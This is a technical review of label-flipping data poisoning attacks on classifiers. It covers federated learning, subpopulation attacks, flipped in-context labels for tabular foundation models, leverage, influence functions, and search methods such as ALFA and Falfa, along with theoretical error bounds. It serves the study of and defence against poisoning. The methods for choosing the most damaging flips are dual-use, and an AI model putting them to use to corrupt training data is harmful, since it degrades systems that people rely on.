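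Other federated networks failed with far fewer than half of their participants malicious. In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) tested four existing defences on CIC-Darknet2020, a dataset of network traffic. With 20% of participants malicious, the model recognised less than 1.5% of the attacked class under every defence. With 10% malicious it recognised 60 to 80%, but with 5% only 15 to 36%. This may be because the smaller group of attackers held more of the attacked class, as the participants held very unequal shares of each class.

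In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) had 40% of participants swap labels in both directions, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. The pooled labels would still favour the true class by 60 to 40, yet accuracy without a defence was about 50% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. Averaging separately trained models is evidently not the same as training on the pooled labels, probably because honest participants barely change a model that already predicts their labels, while malicious ones change it a lot. The bound does not hide the damage here because the swaps attack every class.

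### Groups within a class

An attacker can target less than a whole class. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried to ruin a model's predictions for one group of similar inputs and leave the rest intact. Their attacker has separate data from the same source as the training set, picks examples from the target group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The original examples keep their correct labels, so this is not quite label flipping. But if the attacker adds as many mislabeled examples as the group already has, half the group's labels are wrong, the same proportion as if the attacker had flipped half of the original labels.

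The simpler way to choose a group needs no model. In census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the attacker picks people by education, race and sex. With two false examples for every true one, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Across the five worst-hit groups, error rose by an average of 19.5 percentage points.

The other way is to train a network on the separate data and look for clusters in its internal representation of the inputs. With the same ratio of false to true examples, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters in the census data fell by an average of 36.7 points. On CIFAR-10, adding 126 images raised a large pretrained network's error by 74 points on the worst-hit of 100 clusters. The increase on a typical cluster would have been smaller.

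The attack does more damage when the attacker knows the victim's architecture. With one false example for every true one, the five worst-hit clusters on CIFAR-10 lost an average of 61.6 points of accuracy when the attacker found them with the victim's architecture, and 15.7 points when the attacker used a different network. Clusters made from the raw pixels also worked, lowering accuracy by 18.7 points against a smaller network, compared with 32.7 for clusters made from that network's last layer.

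### Labels supplied along with the question

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many tables other than the user's. To classify a row, the user gives the model that row along with labelled rows, much like examples in a chatbot's prompt, and the model's parameters stay fixed. An attacker can therefore flip the labels in those rows after training has finished.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, gave two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, 2,000 labelled records of network traffic, half benign and half malicious, and relabelled some of the malicious ones as benign. On the dataset CIC-IDS2017, both models stayed above 99% accuracy at a 10% flip rate. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 scored 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between the five trials. On a second dataset, the scores at 20% were similar, with TabPFN-2.5 at 99.6%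 and TabICL at 86.9%. If the percentages count all 2,000 rows, as they do for the backdoors in the same study, 20% means that 40% of the malicious rows carried a false label. That is less than half, so TabICL's accuracy fell at a lower flip rate than the formula predicts for clear inputs.

The study reports only overall accuracy for these flips. An intruder would care more about the share of attacks that the model now classifies as benign, which could have risen by much more than the ten points or so that accuracy fell. The experiment also does not show whether these models are more or less fragile than ordinary ones, because the comparison model, XGBoost, was trained on clean labels throughout and its accuracy of 99.8% was never tested against flips.

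### Knowledge of the task, not of the learner

Whether these attackers have partial knowledge depends on the definition. They can read at least some of the training labels, which counts as knowing part of the data, but a random flipper also has to read a label to replace it with a wrong one. The only other thing a class-directed attacker knows is what the classes mean, which is not on Demontis and colleagues' list of four kinds of knowledge. Tolpegin and colleagues stress that their attack requires no knowledge of the architecture, the loss function or the overall distribution of the data. It makes more sense to treat knowing what the classes mean as knowledge of the task, and to keep "partial knowledge" for attackers who know or approximate something about how the victim learns. By that standard, choosing census groups by education, race and sex needs no knowledge of the learner, while clustering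 inputs with a network like the victim's does.

An attacker who knows what the classes mean can tell which mistake would be useful, but not which would be easiest to cause. In most of Tolpegin and colleagues' comparisons, airplane-to-bird flips did more harm than dog-to-cat flips. They had expected dog-to-cat flips to do the most harm, because the clean model already mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds. Later attackers therefore used the model to choose the target class. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that extract features from the attacker's own data with the shared model, which every participant in federated learning receives anyway. These attacks then target the class whose false labels produce the smallest gradient, meaning the one that requires the least change to the model.

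## What makes one label more damaging than another

An attacker with full knowledge of the learner can test a set of flips by training on a copy of the data with those labels flipped and counting the model's mistakes on correctly labelled examples, but finding a damaging set to test is hard.

### A search with training inside it

Xiao and colleagues write the task as an optimization. The correct labels are y₁, …, yₙ, and the attacker chooses new labels z₁, …, zₙ to

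maximize R(f_z), where f_z is the model trained on the pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ) and zᵢ differs from yᵢ for at most L examples.

R is the error of the trained model on correctly labelled data. Choosing z is a bilevel problem because the attacker has to solve another optimization, training the model, to score each choice. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* describes such problems as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner then fits whatever data it receives.

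R is an average over unseen inputs, so the attacker must estimate it. Xiao and colleagues use the training set with its original labels. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, give the attacker a separate validation set from the same source. This requires more data, but it avoids overestimating the damage when a network memorizes every flip. Such a network gets the flipped examples wrong by their original labels, so it looks damaged on the training set even if it classifies new inputs perfectly.

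### One far point and four near ones

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts the sign of wx. Its owner fits y = wx by least squares, choosing w to minimize the sum of (yᵢ − wxᵢ)², which gives

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ².

The correct label of each point is the sign of x, and the five training points lie at |x| = 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. With correct labels, each xᵢyᵢ equals |xᵢ|, so w = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5)/(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 25) = 9/29. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term in the numerator and does not change the denominator.

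| Labels flipped | w | Inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/29 | None |
| One near point | 7/29 | None |
| All four near points | 1/29 | None |
| The far point | −1/29 | All |

A negative w reverses every prediction, so one flip ruins the model where four others do not cause a single mistake.

In statistics, the leverage of a point is the change in the model's output at that point when its own label changes by one unit. Here it equals x²/Σxᵢ², which is 25/29 for the far point and 1/29 for each near one. A flip changes the label by two units, so flipping the far point moves the output there by 50/29, from 45/29 to −5/29. Because leverage depends only on the inputs, an attacker who can read the features and knows that the learner uses least squares can rank the points by leverage without looking at any labels.

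With one feature, a point's leverage increases with its distance from the boundary. With several features, a point close to the boundary can still have high leverage if it is far from the other data in another direction.

### What counts as damage

The attacker wants to raise test error, but test error provides little guidance in a search for damaging flips. In the example, four near flips move w eight ninths of the way to zero, while the test error stays at zero throughout. An attacker who tried flips one at a time would see no difference in test error between a near flip and no flip.

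A surrogate loss, a smoother quantity used in place of the error, changes with each flip. When the attacker flips the four near points, the total squared loss on all five points, measured against the correct labels, doubles from 64/29 to 128/29, yet the model makes no mistakes. A large rise in loss therefore doesn't guarantee a rise in error. Xiao and colleagues use the hinge loss plus the SVM's ½‖w‖² term, so a flip can also score higher by narrowing the margin, whether or not the model makes more mistakes.

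They also consider how far the boundary of a linear classifier rotates. If the data spread evenly in all directions around a point on the boundary, the share of inputs that change class is the angle divided by 180°, so a rotation of 18° changes 10% of predictions. Xiao and colleagues justify this measure by assuming uniformly distributed data. Real data have gaps, and a boundary can swing through one without changing any prediction. It can also slide sideways and change many predictions without rotating at all. (Their printed formula maximizes the cosine of the angle, which would keep the boundary still. Their description makes clear that they want the largest rotation.)

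An attacker can simplify the bilevel problem by maximizing the learner's own training loss on the altered data, but *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* warns that this loss may not reflect the damage on test data. In the five-point example, the training loss is 144/29 whether the attacker flips the far label or the four near ones, yet the model gets everything wrong in the first case and everything right in the second.

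### Why the best set is hard to find

In least squares, flipping a label in the example moves w by −2|x|/29 regardless of the other flips, so the effects on w add up. The effects on the loss do not. If the attacker flips a set S, the squared loss on the correct labels rises by

4 Σ yᵢyⱼhᵢⱼ,

where i and j both run over S, and hᵢⱼ is the change in the output at point i per unit change in the label of point j. The terms with i = j are the leverages. The others measure how flips interact. One near flip adds 4/29 to the loss, and four near flips add 64/29, which is sixteen times as much. With more features, some interactions are negative, and flips that do harm separately can partly cancel.

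Xiao and colleagues state without proof that the attacker's problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The number of possible sets of flips is not enough to prove this. There are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose fifty labels out of ten thousand, but if the damage from each flip simply added up, the attacker could score each label once and flip the fifty with the highest scores.

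The interactions between flips make the problem hard. One can construct a least-squares training set whose interaction terms copy the links in a network. Finding the L most damaging flips then amounts to finding the L most closely linked members of the network, which is NP-hard. This result is about the worst datasets, though, and an attacker needs only a good set of flips, not the best one.

### Support vector machines and the cap on weights

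A linear SVM trained on the same five points, with C = 1 and no offset b, learns w = 1 when the labels are correct. The near points lie on the edge of the strip, and the far point lies well outside it on the correct side, at f(x) = 5. The far point is not a support vector, but if an attacker flips its label, w becomes −0.2 and the model misclassifies every point.

Flipping the near points one after another gives this sequence:

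| Near labels flipped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first flip leaves w at 1 because the three remaining correct points are enough to hold it there. After the second flip, the near points cancel out, and w shrinks until the far point reaches the edge of the strip and prevents w from shrinking further. The next two flips don't change w. In an SVM, flip effects therefore don't add up even on w. An attacker who measured each near flip separately would find no effect and would miss a pair that cuts w by 80%.

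In least squares, a point's pull on w grows without limit as the model's output moves away from the point's label. In an SVM, the cap C limits that pull to at most C|x|. But C does not limit |x|, so in a linear SVM the far point can still pull with a force of 5C, against 4C for the four near points together. For this dataset, flipping the far point's label reverses the model at any value of C.

Flipping labels far from the boundary gives an attacker less of an advantage when the boundary is curved. With the widely used RBF kernel, the similarity between two inputs is at most 1 and shrinks with distance. An example can therefore contribute no more than C, the SVM's limit on each example's weight, to the output at any point, and it contributes almost nothing far away. This fits what Xiao and colleagues found on five real datasets, where flipping the labels farthest from the boundary worked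 rather well against linear SVMs but not against SVMs with an RBF kernel. Still, with 20% of labels flipped, choosing the farthest, the nearest or random examples barely brought the error to 30%, while the search methods brought it close to 50%.

In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%, even though earlier theoretical work had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF as protection against tampering. They point out that a bounded kernel limits an attacker who can move inputs arbitrarily far, which a label flipper cannot do. A flexible boundary may also be easier to bend with a few well-placed flips.

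### Estimating a flip without retraining

Retraining once for every candidate flip is slow. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a method from statistics to estimate how a training example affects a model without retraining it. When the parameters θ minimize the average training loss, giving one example (x, y) slightly more weight shifts θ at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y) per unit of added weight. ∇ℓ is the gradient of that example's loss, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around its minimum.

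A flip takes weight 1/n away from (x, y) and gives it to (x, −y). The estimated change in the parameters is therefore

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(x, −y) − ∇ℓ(x, y)].

Multiplying the estimated change in the model's parameters from a label flip by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated change in test loss. The attacker can solve one system of equations involving H, the Hessian of the training loss, and reuse the answer for every training example, so a single training run is enough to rank all the labels by estimated damage.

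For the least-squares example, the formula gives −2|x|/29, which is exact because H does not depend on the labels. The formula is much less accurate for deletions because they change H. Deleting the far point raises w to 1, but the influence estimate is 0.41.

*DIVINE* (2021) works out the formula for logistic regression, where the bracket reduces to yx. The bracket therefore doesn't depend on the model's confidence in the example, though H still does. For a deletion, the corresponding term is yx times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model is 90% sure of the correct label, the estimated effect of a flip is ten times that of a deletion.

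The model's confidence varies between examples, so the examples with the most influence when deleted are not always those with the most influence when flipped. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) introduced a method that selects examples specifically for relabelling, and tested it on a logistic regression trained on movie reviews. Relabelling the selected examples shifted the model's predictions more than relabelling the same number of examples ranked highest by influence functions or by several other methods.

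The derivation in *DIVINE* assumes a convex loss that is twice differentiable. The hinge loss is not differentiable at the point where an example enters the strip, and w drops suddenly at such a point in the SVM example. The loss of a deep network is not convex. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) avoided this problem on one dataset by freezing all but the top layer of a pretrained network. Its attack flipped the most influential label, then recalculated the influences before choosing the next, which partly accounts for interactions between flips. The paper calls its attacks "quite straightforward" and says that better ones should be possible.

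### Which wrong label to assign

With k classes, the attacker chooses both an example and one of k − 1 wrong labels for it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so there are 450,000 possible single flips. Influence estimates extend directly to this case. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) treats a label change as removing the old example and adding the same input with the new label. The attacker can estimate the effect of the removal once, then estimate the effect of the addition for each wrong label and choose the most damaging one.

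Suppose a least-squares model gives each class a score, and a test photograph of a truck scores 0.50 for "truck", 0.40 for "car" and 0.10 for "bird". Suppose also that, for some of the training trucks, each one relabelled moves 0.02 of this photograph's score from "truck" to the new label. If the attacker relabels these trucks as cars, each flip narrows the gap between "truck" and "car" by 0.04, and three flips make the model predict "car". If the attacker relabels them as birds, each flip narrows that gap by only 0.02, so it takes six flips to change the prediction, which again becomes "car" even though no truck was relabelled as a car.

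For a single image, then, the runner-up class is the easiest target. The best choice is less obvious for an attacker who wants to raise the overall error, because they have to add up the effects over many images with different runners-up. In Tolpegin and colleagues' federated learning experiments, flips between the two classes that the clean model confused most were usually not the most harmful.

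### Limits that apply to every learner

Leverage explains how a label can cause a particular learner to make errors, while learning theory covers how much damage an attacker can do to any learner, regardless of its design or how much data it has.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) traces the basic argument to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. The argument uses two rules that differ on a single input. Suppose 20% of a company's email is the same newsletter. One rule labels the newsletter spam, the other labels it legitimate, and they agree about all other email. If the attacker flips half of the newsletter's labels, which is 10% of all labels, the data look the same whichever rule is true. A filter that always gives the newsletter the same verdict will then be wrong about 20% of all email under one of the rules. In general, an attacker who flips a share η of the labels can force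 such a filter into an error of 2η.

A filter that tosses a coin for each copy of the newsletter does better. It is wrong about half the copies under either rule, so its error is η, or 10%. Blanc proves that, given enough data, randomized classifiers can get arbitrarily close to this error in general. He also shows that the extra error of a fixed classifier comes entirely from "heavy" inputs, which, like the newsletter, each make up a noticeable share of the data. Without them, a randomized classifier can be converted into a fixed one with about the same error. For a collection of distinct photographs, the relevant limit is therefore closer to η than to 2η.

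Other limits apply to attackers who can also change inputs. In Kearns and Li (1993), *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, chance selects a share η of the examples, and the attacker replaces each of those with any input and label. The attacker cannot choose which correct examples disappear. To hide the correct label of an input that occurs with probability p, the attacker therefore needs enough false copies, η, to match the surviving true ones, (1 − η)p. This is possible for any p up to η/(1 − η), which is the error the attacker can force. The attacker in Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), *PAC learning with nasty noise*, sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. This attacker can turn true copies directly into false ones, which raises the limit to 2η.

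The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, with the value for η = 10% in brackets. Blanc supplied the results for randomized classifiers.

| Model | What is wrong | Who selects the examples | Fixed classifier | Randomized classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise, η below ½ | Label | Chance | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
| Malicious noise | Input and label | Chance | η/(1 − η) (11.1%) | Half of that (5.6%) |
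| Nasty noise | Input and label | Attacker | 2η (20%) | 1.5η (15%), or η if the learner knows the input distribution |
| Nasty classification noise | Label | Attacker | 2η (20%) | η (10%) |

The last row describes label flipping, except that the number of flips varies slightly around ηn instead of having a fixed maximum.

Xiao and colleagues give η/(1 − η) as a lower bound on test error under "stochastic" label noise and 2η under adversarial label noise, citing Kearns and Li and Bshouty and colleagues. The 2η bound is right for fixed classifiers, but the η/(1 − η) bound is wrong for random label noise. Kearns and Li proved it for malicious noise, where chance selects the examples but an adversary decides what goes in them. Random label noise imposes no such lower bound. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach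 arbitrarily high accuracy at any fixed noise rate below one half, though they need more data as the rate rises. Kearns and Li do derive the same formula for random label noise in one special case, where the learner receives examples of only one class and knows only an upper limit on the noise rate.

A learner can come close to the 2η limit by choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If some available classifier is perfect on clean data, it disagrees with at most a share η of the labels after the attack. The chosen classifier disagrees with no more than that, so the two classifiers differ on at most 2η of the training inputs. On the five points, the far flip that makes least squares fail does not affect this learner, because a positive w disagrees with one label and a negative w with four. If the attacker flips the four near labels instead, this learner picks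 a negative w and gets every point wrong, while least squares still picks a positive w. The guarantee also requires enough data to rule out bad classifiers that happen to fit the training labels. A deep network that can fit any labelling of its training set, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did, may agree with every false label, in which case minimizing disagreements gives no protection.

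## Searching for the worst set of labels with full knowledge of the learner

An attacker with full knowledge could in principle test every possible set of flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), tried this for 20 flips among 300 training examples. There were more than 7 × 10³⁰ sets to check, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Practical methods test only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, and they differ mainly in how they select them.

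### One flip at a time

Paudice and colleagues build the set of flipped labels greedily. The attacker flips one label, trains the model, measures the loss on a validation set and restores the label, then does the same for every other label. The attacker then makes the most damaging flip permanent and repeats the process with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 training runs. Choosing 50 among 10,000 would take almost 500,000.

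Paudice and colleagues tested the attack on linear classifiers with the hinge loss, each trained on 100 examples, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. Flipping 20 labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 on breast cancer diagnoses, by 4.5 on spam and by 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s. They did not report the effect of 20 random flips, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from choosing which labels to flip. The digit classifier had 784 pixels as features and only 100 training examples, so it could easily fit false labels of any kind.

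A greedy attacker can also miss flips that do harm only in combination, like those of the near points in the five-point SVM example. If the attacker could not flip the far point, it would see no difference between the options for its first flip and would have to choose one arbitrarily.

### Confident examples and a common direction

The heuristic that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced in 2011 needs one training run for each candidate set of flips, not one for each candidate flip. In the version that Xiao and colleagues set out in 2015, the attacker trains an SVM on the correct labels and gives every example a score,

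vᵢ = αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂qᵢ,

then flips the L examples with the lowest scores. The first term is the example's weight in the SVM as a share of the cap C. The second, sᵢ, measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary, and qᵢ measures the same thing for a boundary drawn at random. Both are scaled so that their largest value is 1, and β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.1. An example at the cap therefore starts with a score of 1, which the other two terms can rarely offset, and the attacker mostly flips examples that have little or no weight. These are the ones that the SVM classifies confidently, and a false label is likely to turn them into support vectors.

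The score favours positive examples on the random boundary's positive side and negative examples on its negative side. Flipping them gives each the opposite of the label that boundary would assign, so together the flips pull the SVM towards the reverse of the boundary. Flips chosen for confidence alone might pull in different directions and partly cancel out. The attacker doesn't know which direction would do the most harm, so they draw many random boundaries, train an SVM on each resulting set of labels and keep the best set. The 2011 version keeps the set that gives the highest test error, while the 2015 version, called alfa-tilt, keeps the set that rotates the SVM's boundary the most.

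### Alternating between the labels and the model

ALFA, the method that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2012, has a less direct objective. It looks for altered labels that the original SVM fits badly and a new SVM fits well, by minimizing

½‖w‖² + C Σ (new SVM's loss − original SVM's loss),

where w belongs to the new SVM and both losses use the altered labels. If the new SVM is comfortable with labels that the original one finds badly wrong, the two must disagree about many inputs.

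The best labels and the new SVM depend on each other, so ALFA alternates between them, fixing one and solving for the other. With the labels fixed, it trains the SVM as usual by solving a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared expression under linear constraints. With the SVM fixed, choosing the labels is a linear program if the attacker allows fractional flips along the way and rounds them at the end. Neither step can raise the objective, so the process converges, though not necessarily to the best set of labels. In the 2012 experiments it took 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 examples.

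ALFA allows a different cost for each flip, since some labels may be riskier to change than others, but the experiments set every cost to 1. The linear program then ranks the examples. An example ranks high if the original SVM places it far on the side of its correct label and the new SVM places it far on the side of the false one. In the first round there is no new SVM, so the attacker flips the examples farthest out on their correct side. Later rounds replace flipped examples that the new SVM still classifies correctly with others that it now misclassifies. With a budget of one flip on the five points, ALFA picks the far point in the first round and keeps it in later rounds.

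*Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) adapts the idea to models trained with the cross-entropy loss, as most neural networks are. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The paper's method, Falfa, starts from random flips, trains a new model and compares it with the original. The most valuable examples to flip are those whose correct label had the largest drop in log-odds between the two models, where log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and p is the label's probability. The attacker flips these instead, retrains, and repeats until the labels stop changing. Falfa selects the examples with a linear-programming solver, but sorting them by their drop in log-odds would give the same answer, because every flip counts equally toward the attacker's limit.

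Falfa needed two rounds on average, against more than five for ALFA. It took 22 seconds against ALFA's 406 on the dataset where the gap was widest, and 5.3 against 7.4 on another. Across ten tabular datasets, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by about one point on average, while ALFA and Falfa each lowered it by between seven and eight. ALFA did far more damage on a dataset for predicting where proteins sit in yeast cells (10.4 points against 2.3), and Falfa did more on one of speech sounds (11.6 against 6.8). Chang and colleagues used an SVM for ALFA and a small neural network for Falfa, so these figures compare different models as well as different searches.

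Neither method measures the new model's error on correctly labelled data. A model flexible enough to fit each flipped example separately could satisfy the objective and still classify most new inputs correctly. But the objective also favours false labels that are easy to learn, which helps the attacker because the owner could mistake a ruined dataset for an easy one. Chang and colleagues found that random flips lowered accuracy on the training labels about as fast as test accuracy, whereas on a hard dataset, accuracy on the training labels rose as the attacker flipped more of them.

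### Fractional labels and growing clusters

In 2015, Xiao and colleagues added two more searches. The first, alfa-cr, lets each label take any value in a range around −1 and +1. The attacker calculates how a slight change in each label would affect the damage, moves all the labels a small step in the direction that increases it, retrains the SVM and repeats. At regular intervals, the attacker fully flips the labels that have moved the most, raising the total number of flips by one each time until it reaches L.

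The formula for these slight changes assumes that no example becomes a support vector or stops being one. It therefore gives zero for every example that has no weight in the SVM. Such an example is already on the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin, so changing its label from 1 to 0.99 doesn't affect the model. In the five-point example, the far point has no weight, so the formula gives zero even though flipping that point's label would reverse the whole model. Alfa-cr can change the labels of such points only after other changes have turned them into support vectors. The 2011 heuristic, by contrast, starts with the examples that have no weight.

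The second search, correlated clusters, scores whole sets of flips by the number of mistakes they cause. It works as follows:

1. The attacker picks several labels at random. Each one, flipped alone, is the start of a cluster.
2. For each cluster, the attacker tries a random selection of about L changes, where a change adds or removes one flip, and retrains the SVM to score each of them.
3. The attacker makes the best change found in any cluster. The result joins the collection as a new cluster, and the worst cluster drops out.
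4. If a cluster grows beyond L flips, the attacker undoes the flip whose removal is best for the attack.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker uses the most damaging set found. Keeping several clusters makes it less likely that one bad early choice spoils the search, as it can with greedy flipping. Each new cluster requires about L training runs.

### What the search adds

Xiao and colleagues first compared the four 2015 methods (ALFA, alfa-cr, alfa-tilt and correlated clusters) on artificial data with two features, using 200 training examples, 800 test examples and 20 flips. Correlated clusters raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 2.5% to 21.75% on data with a parabolic boundary. No method did the most damage in every test. Alfa-cr and alfa-tilt did more damage than ALFA when a straight line separated the classes, but not when the boundary was a parabola.

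They then drew 500 examples from each of five real datasets, chose the SVM's settings by cross-validation and measured the error on 500 others. In these tests, flipping 20% of the labels brought the error close to 50% with a search, but barely to 30% with the simple strategies. Correlated clusters was the most damaging overall, but on two of the datasets ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as well with much less computation. An error near 50% exceeds the 2η limit, here 40%, which applies to a learner that minimizes disagreements when some classifier is perfect on clean data. The limit doesn't cover the SVM, which minimizes the hinge loss instead. The SVM also had only a few hundred examples to learn from and presumably made some mistakes before the attack.

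The "random" attack in these comparisons was stronger than blind flipping. Xiao and colleagues report that in the artificial-data tests they drew ten random sets of flips and kept the most damaging one. To find that set, the attacker has to train a model on each, which requires the same knowledge of the learner as the other searches. If random sets gave an average error of 10% with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten would typically reach about 13%. The comparison therefore understates the advantage of informed selection over blind flipping, but it is still a useful test of whether an elaborate search beats a crude one with the same knowledge. Drawing more sets would not help the crude search much, because when the budget is large, most random sets contain a similar mix of harmful and harmless flips.

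The 2012 experiments used plain random flips for comparison and averaged the results over 60 repetitions, so they better show how much more damage chosen flips do than random ones. Xiao and colleagues measured the share of labels that each strategy had to flip before an SVM did no better than guessing between two equally large classes. The table shows the averages over their ten datasets, each with 200 training examples.

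| Labels flipped first | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Against a linear SVM, ALFA needed about a third fewer flips than random flipping. Flipping the farthest examples did about as well and requires only one training run and a sort. The paper's text describes ALFA as better for both kernels, but against the linear SVM, flipping the farthest examples took fewer flips on four of the ten datasets. On a dataset of DNA sequences, ALFA did slightly worse than random flipping, at 44.2% against 42.5%.

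The search helped more with the RBF kernel, where ALFA needed about 60% fewer flips than random flipping and a third fewer than farthest-first. On artificial data with a parabolic boundary, flipping 20 of 100 labels raised the error from 5.1% to 9.4% when the labels were chosen at random, 12.9% when the farthest examples were chosen, and 40.8% when ALFA chose them. When the boundary is curved, a distant example affects only its own neighbourhood, so the attacker has to find groups of flips that together bend the boundary.

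The two papers report somewhat different results for farthest-first against curved boundaries. In the 2015 paper it was "not very effective" with the RBF kernel, but in the 2012 paper it beat random flips with that kernel on all ten datasets. The kernel's width may explain the difference. A wide kernel gives an almost straight boundary, which distant points can still move, and the 2015 experiments tuned the width to each dataset.

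The low percentages for the RBF kernel call for some caution, because the 2012 experiments used the same regularization constant for every dataset and some of the SVMs were probably poor before the attack. On one dataset of forest types, random flips of just 6.6% of the labels reduced the SVM to guessing. As the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, the average share of labels that ALFA had to flip against the RBF kernel also rose, from 8.0% to 12.6%, while the share for linear SVMs stayed roughly stable. Results from a few hundred examples may therefore exaggerate the danger to a flexible model trained on many more.

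Xiao and colleagues also attacked the corrected SVM that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had designed to withstand label noise. It resisted random flips, but the flips chosen by ALFA still greatly degraded its performance.

### Worse than chance

In the 2012 comparison, flipping the examples nearest the boundary was less effective than flipping at random on every dataset, with both kernels. Although the nearest examples hold the boundary in place, flipping one raises its loss only slightly. If an example lies just on the correct side, at f(x) = 0.1, flipping its label raises its hinge loss from 0.9 to 1.1, and a slight shift of the boundary offsets the increase. For an example at f(x) = 3, the loss rises from 0 to 4. The nearest examples also lie on both sides and all along the boundary, so the effects of flipping them tend to cancel, while the correctly labelled examples farther out keep the boundary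 roughly where it was.

Choosing flips by a wrong criterion can be worse than choosing them at random, because the attacker may pass over the harmful ones. With the five points, an attacker who starts with the nearest flips four other labels before reaching the far point, while one who flips a single label at random has a one-in-five chance of choosing it.

In *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021) trained a linear SVM to detect attacks on internet-connected devices, using about 3.7 million records of network traffic. They expected that flipping the labels of the records nearest the boundary would do the most harm, because these records determine its orientation. But with half the labels flipped, they reported an accuracy of 61.0% when they chose the nearest records and 44.1% when they chose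 records at random. They concluded that their hypothesis was false and that an attacker should flip distant records instead, though they did not test flipping distant records.

A budget of 50% makes the comparison uneven, because flipping half the labels at random removes all the information in them, whereas flipping the nearest half leaves every other label correct. The scores also don't fit the data, in which only 477 of the 3.7 million records are normal traffic. According to the study, the SVM trained on the nearest flips detected 91.3% of the attacks, yet only 62.1% of its alarms were real. With correct labels for scoring, more than 99.9% of its alarms would have been real even if it had raised one for all 477 normal records. Papadopoulos and colleagues probably scored the model partly against flipped labels, in which case the accuracy figures do not measure the damage. The study also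 gives the accuracy without any flips as 85.9% in one place and 99.9% in another. The 2012 experiments, with balanced test sets and many repetitions, are much better evidence that choosing the nearest examples is a mistake.

### Flips compared with altered inputs

All these searches leave the inputs unchanged. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, doubted that an attacker can do much under that restriction. Their own attacks add new examples and choose both the inputs and the labels. Adding 3% to the training set raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on emails and from 12% to 29% on movie reviews, even though filters discarded the most unusual 5% of each class before training. They found a variant of ALFA "significantly less effective". They concluded that an attacker seems to need control of the inputs to do great damage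 with a small number of examples when the owner filters the data.

Leverage is a reason to take the objection seriously. An attacker who can change only labels needs the owner's data to contain examples with a strong pull, like the far point, whereas one who controls the inputs can create them. A filter puts the label flipper at a further disadvantage, because a confidently classified example with a false label lies far from the other examples with that label and has a high loss. Koh and colleagues used filters that check for these signs, and designed their own attacks to evade them, for instance by placing the false examples close together so that each has near neighbours.

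But in their variant of ALFA, the attacker took examples from the test set, gave them false labels and added them to the training data, while all the original examples kept their correct labels. In the usual label-flipping attack, the false label replaces a true one, so the model loses correct evidence as well as gaining false evidence. This difference can decide whether the attack succeeds. In the five-point example with least squares, flipping the far point's label reverses the model, but adding a second point at the same place with a false label gives w = 4/54, and the model still classifies every point correctly. The SVM also classifies every point correctly after the addition, with w = 0.2.

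The budgets also differ. Koh and colleagues limited the attacker to 3%, reasoning that a real attacker may control only a small part of the data, while the most dramatic results for label flips come from budgets of 10 or 20%. Their test is therefore good evidence that adding a few mislabelled examples has little effect when the dataset is filtered, but it does not show how much damage flipping the same number of existing labels would do to a learner that uses all its data.

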